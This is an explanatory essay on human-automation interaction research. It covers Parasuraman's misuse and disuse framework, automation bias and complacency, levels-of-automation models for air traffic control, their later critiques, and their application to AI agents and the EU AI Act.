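Over-reliance is only one way people's relationship with automation can go wrong. Victor Riley, then at Honeywell, had written his dissertation on when people choose to use automation. In his tribute in the collection by Squire and colleagues, he recalled that soon after reviewing the dissertation, Parasuraman summed up the varieties of reliance in four words that became the title of their joint paper: use, misuse, disuse, abuse.

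In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for the people who must work with it, which tends to leave operators with whatever jobs the machine cannot do.

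Accidents illustrate both misuse and disuse. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, and the accident is a standard example of misuse. In 1987 a freight locomotive ran past its signals at Chase, Maryland, into the path of a passenger train. Investigators found that someone had taped over the warning whistle in the cab, an example of disuse.

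In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, touching down on one side first. Its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for several seconds because the sensors had not yet registered a landing. The designers had a good reason for the lock, since reverse thrust in flight can be fatal. But they gave the pilots no way to override it when the software was wrong, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse.

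The four terms also describe a chain of causes. Managers who install a badly designed alarm (abuse) may teach operators to ignore it (disuse). Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, and argued that designers often forget how rare the fault is when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 5 per cent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 normal checks. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are real, so an operator who learns to ignore this alarm will be right about 98 times in 100.

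A designer can use signal detection theory to address this problem. The table compares this alarm with one that has the same sensitivity (d′ of about 4) but a stricter criterion, so it sounds in only 0.1 per cent of normal checks.

| Alarm's criterion | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Strict | 81 | 100 | 45% |

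The strict alarm catches 18 fewer faults than the lenient one. It may still make the system safer, because people are more likely to act on an alarm when almost half of its warnings are real. A designer who looks only at the alarm's detection rate will choose the lenient setting.

Other researchers soon built on this vocabulary. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, started from the finding that people both under-use automated aids and over-rely on them. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as errors in choosing whether to work with or without the machine. An operator may not realise that there is a choice, or may misjudge how well each option would turn out. This account makes explicit what the 1997 terms only imply, that calling reliance "over-reliance" requires knowing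 how much reliance would have been right.

### Automation bias and the 2010 review

Complacency research dealt mostly with people who monitored machines. During the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who took advice from machines. They used the name automation bias for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for information themselves. This bias leads to errors of omission, when the aid gives no warning of a problem and the person does nothing, and errors of commission, when the person follows wrong advice.

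In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simulation with or without an aid that prompted them about events. The students could see everything they needed on the other instruments. Those with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not prompt them about, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events.

Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated automation bias as a mental shortcut in decision-making and complacency as a lapse in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention was central to both. A person with a trusted aid looks less at the raw information, or looks at it without properly taking it in. This leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a fault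 that the aid failed to flag, and commission errors, in which the person follows the aid's wrong advice.

Their model also explains why the problem grows. How people divide their attention depends on their attitudes, the system's reliability and consistency, and their other work. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they become more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but such failures are rare with good automation.

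In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

That last conclusion is a little too sweeping. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop them from accepting a wrong one. Showing people failures seems to improve their checking more than telling them about failures does, but neither guarantees that they will catch an error.

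### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not show that anyone was complacent. A person with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time, so even someone who divided attention perfectly would miss some faults. Researchers can call people complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would.

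In the 1993 set-up, a fault that the software missed stayed visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would on average catch half of these faults. To be sure of catching them all, they would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes, to find the two faults that the more reliable software missed. Whether the extra glances are worthwhile depends on how much they would impair tracking and fuel management, the tasks the experimenters had told people to concentrate on. People also had good reason to look less often than they had during manual practice, when they had to catch all 16 malfunctions themselves.

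The comparison between constant and variable software is harder to explain away. Averaged over both reliability levels, the two groups had the same number of failures to catch and the same instructions, yet the group with variable software caught more than twice as many. This shows that steady automation reduces checking, but not that people checked too little, since it may be sensible to check more often when a machine's reliability keeps changing. Bahner and her colleagues came closer to showing that people check too little. They worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, and found that people looked at too few of them.

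Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in 2004. They called complacency and similar terms "folk models", everyday words that relabel an event without explaining it. An investigator who writes that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent may have no evidence of complacency except the missed failure. Dekker and Hollnagel also thought such terms were impossible to disprove and too easy to apply to unrelated cases.

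In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied by defending three concepts that critics had attacked together: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that each concept has its own measures, is supported by many experiments, and helps to predict how people will perform and to diagnose what went wrong. Dekker and several colleagues answered in 2010 that this defence showed too much confidence in the field's own concepts.

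Dekker and Hollnagel are right about many accident reports, where "complacent" often means little more than "should have noticed". Their criticism fits the experiments less well. Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted before they ran the study that variable reliability would improve detection, and the result could have gone the other way. One could also state the finding without the word "complacency", by saying that people with several tasks detect fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant than when it varies.

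### Advice from AI

Researchers have recently studied similar questions in people who take advice from language models. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw only correct recommendations, while the other half saw deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second.

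This agrees with what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about experts and training. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group's lack of helpful advice on three cases, rather than from harm done by the wrong advice. Six cases are also too few to show whether physicians check less as they get used to good advice, the effect Parasuraman measured in 1993.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

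Judging by the 2010 review, awareness alone will not do much. Experimental support is stronger for measures that change what people do, such as regular spells of manual work or practice with an aid that fails. Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

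## Types and levels of automation: how much to hand to the machine

Regular manual work and practice with failures help people supervise existing automation, but a designer must first decide how much of the job the machine should do. Parasuraman published his best-known answer in 2000 with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It began as a revision of a scale that Sheridan had helped draw up for underwater robots.

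### One scale from manual to automatic

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control unmanned vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided, so a person and a computer had to share it. At MIT, where Sheridan worked, a student was developing an arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The operator could then repeat the routine by pressing one button.

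Sheridan and Verplank arranged the ways of sharing control in ten levels. The table paraphrases a later version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person |
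| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it is programmed to judge that necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A car's navigation system works at level 4 when it recommends a route and the driver steers. An office computer that restarts in ten minutes unless the user postpones the restart works at level 6. In the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a panel that included Parasuraman and Sheridan guessed that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher. They suggested level 2 or 1 for a babysitting robot, if people wanted one at all.

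The scale covers only the choice of what to do. A radar display that fades out irrelevant aircraft and calculates when two others will come closest spares a controller much mental work, but it ranks at level 1, the same as having no computer, because it doesn't propose a course of action. The scale also assigns the same level whether a controller reads a recommended instruction over the radio or sends it with a single keystroke. And because it runs from human control to machine control, it implies that a person must lose whatever control the machine gains, even though the better display gives a controller more command of the traffic.

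### The air traffic control panel

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worked on these problems together before writing the 2000 paper. In 1994 the Federal Aviation Administration asked the National Research Council to study automation in air traffic control. Members of a congressional subcommittee feared that modernisation would leave controllers unable to step in when the software failed. Wickens chaired the panel, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Earl Wiener were among its members.

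*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Mavor and colleagues, 1998) sets out the panel's conclusions. Its front matter lists Parasuraman as a member of the panel but not of the Committee on Human Factors, which confirms that his work on the panel was separate from his later service on the committee.

The panel kept the ten levels for decisions and added a scale for information. A system scored high on information if it could filter data, send them to the people who needed them, combine them into something more useful, indicate how certain they were, cross-check its sensors and answer users' requests. For carrying out an action, the panel recognised only two settings, manual and automatic. It also cautioned that its levels were relative, so the step from 4 to 5 might not equal the step from 8 to 9.

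Air traffic controllers are poor at noticing rare events and projecting several flight paths, but good at solving unfamiliar problems. The National Research Council panel therefore favoured a high level of automation for information, provided it was reliable. For decisions, it recommended high levels only where uncertainty and risk were low, as in handing an aircraft over to the next controller. Telling an aircraft to change course is riskier, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may get the instruction wrong. For such decisions, the panel wanted automation to go no higher than level 4, at which the machine recommends one option. It also wanted controllers to issue the instruction themselves, by hand or voice, to encourage them to read it first.

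Given the research on automation bias, that last safeguard looks weak, because speaking an instruction aloud does not oblige anyone to check it.

The National Research Council panel worried most about recovery after a failure. Controllers who leave a task to software lose some of their skill and some of their awareness of the traffic, so they take longer to respond. Automation may also allow more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time to respond. According to the panel, safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time needed.

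If two airliners fly towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, the gap between them closes by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the software fails when they are 40 miles apart, they will come within 5 miles of each other, a common minimum separation, in about 131 seconds. If a controller in good practice needs 70 seconds to notice the problem and get an aircraft turned, and one who is out of practice needs 110 (both figures are invented), the first has about a minute to spare and the second has 21 seconds. If the aircraft are only 25 miles apart when the software fails, both controllers have 75 seconds, and the second is too late. Because the slowest responses may be the ones that matter, the panel warned policy makers not to rely on median response times.

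### The model of 2000 and its procedure

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the panel's information scale in two. This gave four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high, and action is no longer treated as simply manual or automatic. Miller, writing in Systems, Man & Cybernetics, admired Sheridan for co-authoring a paper that in effect overturned his earlier scale.

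The paper also contains a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer first divides the job among the four functions and proposes a level for each. The next step is to ask how people would perform at that level, using what the authors called the primary criteria:

- **Mental workload.** Automation should reduce it, but a machine that is awkward to set up or instruct can add to it.
- **Situation awareness.** People are less likely to notice a change when someone or something else makes it.
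- **Complacency.** People may stop checking a machine that usually works.
- **Loss of skill.** People get worse at tasks they no longer perform.

These criteria give a range of levels, from the lowest that helps to the highest that does no serious harm. The designer then narrows the range with secondary criteria, chiefly the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong decision or action would cause. Parasuraman and his coauthors defined risk as the harm from an error multiplied by its probability. An error that could cause a collision can therefore rule out a high level of automation even if it is rare. The designer repeats the steps after any change to the design.

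Parasuraman and his co-authors used air traffic control as one of their examples. The table applies their reasoning to the two converging airliners, starting from an ambitious first proposal.

| Function | Work to be done | First proposal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Track both aircraft | High | High |
| Analysing information | Predict that they will come too close | High | High, if predictions prove reliable |
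| Deciding | Choose which aircraft turns, and where | Level 6: proceeds unless vetoed | Level 4: recommends one turn |
| Acting | Send the instruction | Automatic | Controller sends it |

The first two proposals pass the primary criteria because they relieve controllers of work they do badly and leave them to solve the problem. Level 6 fails because a controller who only has to refrain from vetoing will get little practice at resolving conflicts, has little reason to study each one, and may not know which way the aircraft are turning when the software fails. The secondary criteria also count against Level 6, since wind and pilots' intentions make the prediction uncertain and an error could be catastrophic. Under the same criteria, if the software gives too many false warnings, controllers will ignore it, and the designer will have to improve it or settle for a lower level.

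Parasuraman and his co-authors made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. They cited a system that pulls a combat aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

The procedure has no formula for weighing the criteria against one another, so two competent designers could agree on every fact about the airliners and still disagree about whether a lighter workload is worth some loss of skill. The procedure is more like a checklist that makes designers consider the operator before they settle on a design, which many had not been doing.

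### Do people pay for higher automation when it fails?

The model is useful only if it matters which function a machine takes over. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested this with a simulated military task in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the information, while three others recommended decisions. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When the more reliable aids were wrong, people's accuracy fell more with the recommendations than with the organised information. Someone who has only the information still has to compare the options, and so may notice the mistake.

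In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They combined the model's two dimensions into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes over a later function or works at a higher level within one. They then ranked each experiment's conditions by degree and tested whether the results rose or fell with rank.

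As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. Situation awareness also fell, and people did worse when the automation failed. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The air traffic panel had set its limit for risky tasks near the same point 16 years earlier.

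Much of this evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the predicted trade-off between routine and failure performance in expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. In an earlier paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they had traced their "road to disillusionment" with such models through simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where research on operators and automation went back to 1997.

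In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that weaknesses in the 2020 study's simulation, measures and results limited the conclusions it could support. As their title indicates, they accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in the study, but denied that it was a fair test of what happens when automation fails.

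Both sides have a point. A study that finds no difference may have been too small or too insensitive to detect one, and expert crews are hard to recruit in large numbers. But a model meant for designers of control rooms ought to predict what happens in control rooms. Trained crews can rely on colleagues, written procedures and alarms, which most laboratory participants lack and which may prevent some of the harm. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson added that "automation failure" is a crude concept. They examined several airline accidents and found failures much more complex than the simple faults experimenters usually arrange.

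The human factors researcher David Kaber had also questioned how much levels of automation help designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address part of the criticism. For now, designers have better reason to test for the lumberjack effect in their own systems than to assume its size from laboratory results.

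### Delegating to the machine

Parasuraman had already criticised the model himself in 2003, when he and Chris Miller presented *Beyond Levels of Automation*. They argued that the model used abstract stages instead of the actual tasks people perform. Resolving a conflict between two aircraft involves many smaller jobs, such as checking the weather, finding a free altitude and warning the next controller. Each has its own information, decisions and actions. A single level of automation for "deciding" doesn't distinguish between these jobs, but a controller may want to hand over some of them today and different ones tomorrow.

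Miller and Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to automation as they would to a capable subordinate. A manager can state a goal and leave the method open, set limits on the method, or dictate every step. To delegate this way, the person and the machine need a shared list of tasks and subtasks. Miller compared it to a sports team's playbook, in which the name of a play stands for a set of coordinated moves.

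With delegation, the person, not the system, decides when to shift work between them. Researchers call this adaptable, as opposed to adaptive, automation. The air traffic panel had recommended considering it wherever designers wanted a high level of automation for decisions. However, giving instructions adds to the person's workload. Miller and Parasuraman later described the choice as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability, since the less a person specifies, the less certain they can be of what the machine will do.

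Parasuraman, Miller, Scott Galster, Peter Squire and Hiroshi Furukawa reported tests of the idea in 2005. They used RoboFlag, a computer game in which a person directs a team of up to eight simulated robots to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. The player could call automated plays, steer robots by setting points for them to travel through, or do both.

In the first of three experiments, missions were shorter and more often successful with the delegation interface when players could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The second experiment compared using only plays or only manual steering with being free to mix them. Players did best when they could mix the two, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

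The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the player's instructions could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight, probably because choosing how to delegate takes time and a player with eight robots has little of it. This limits the case for delegation, since people most need help from automation when they have too much to do. The experiments also used a game with simple robots, and the authors called the evidence initial.

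### Recent uses

Air traffic control is now moving towards the higher levels of automation that the 1998 panel treated with caution. De Rooij (2025), in a doctoral dissertation at Delft, attributes this to better computing and artificial intelligence, and to hopes of easing a worldwide shortage of controllers while traffic grows. The dissertation opens with Peter Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond will rarely respond when they need to. Writing about manufacturing, Johnson (2025) cites the 2014 meta-analysis as evidence that higher automation improves routine work but worsens recovery from failure.

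Researchers have also applied levels to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In 2025 K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This is again a single scale, and it has the problem that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had tried to solve, because an agent may be free to search for flights and compare prices but have to ask before it buys a ticket. Under their 2000 model, a designer would set a high level for searching and comparing and a low one for the purchase.
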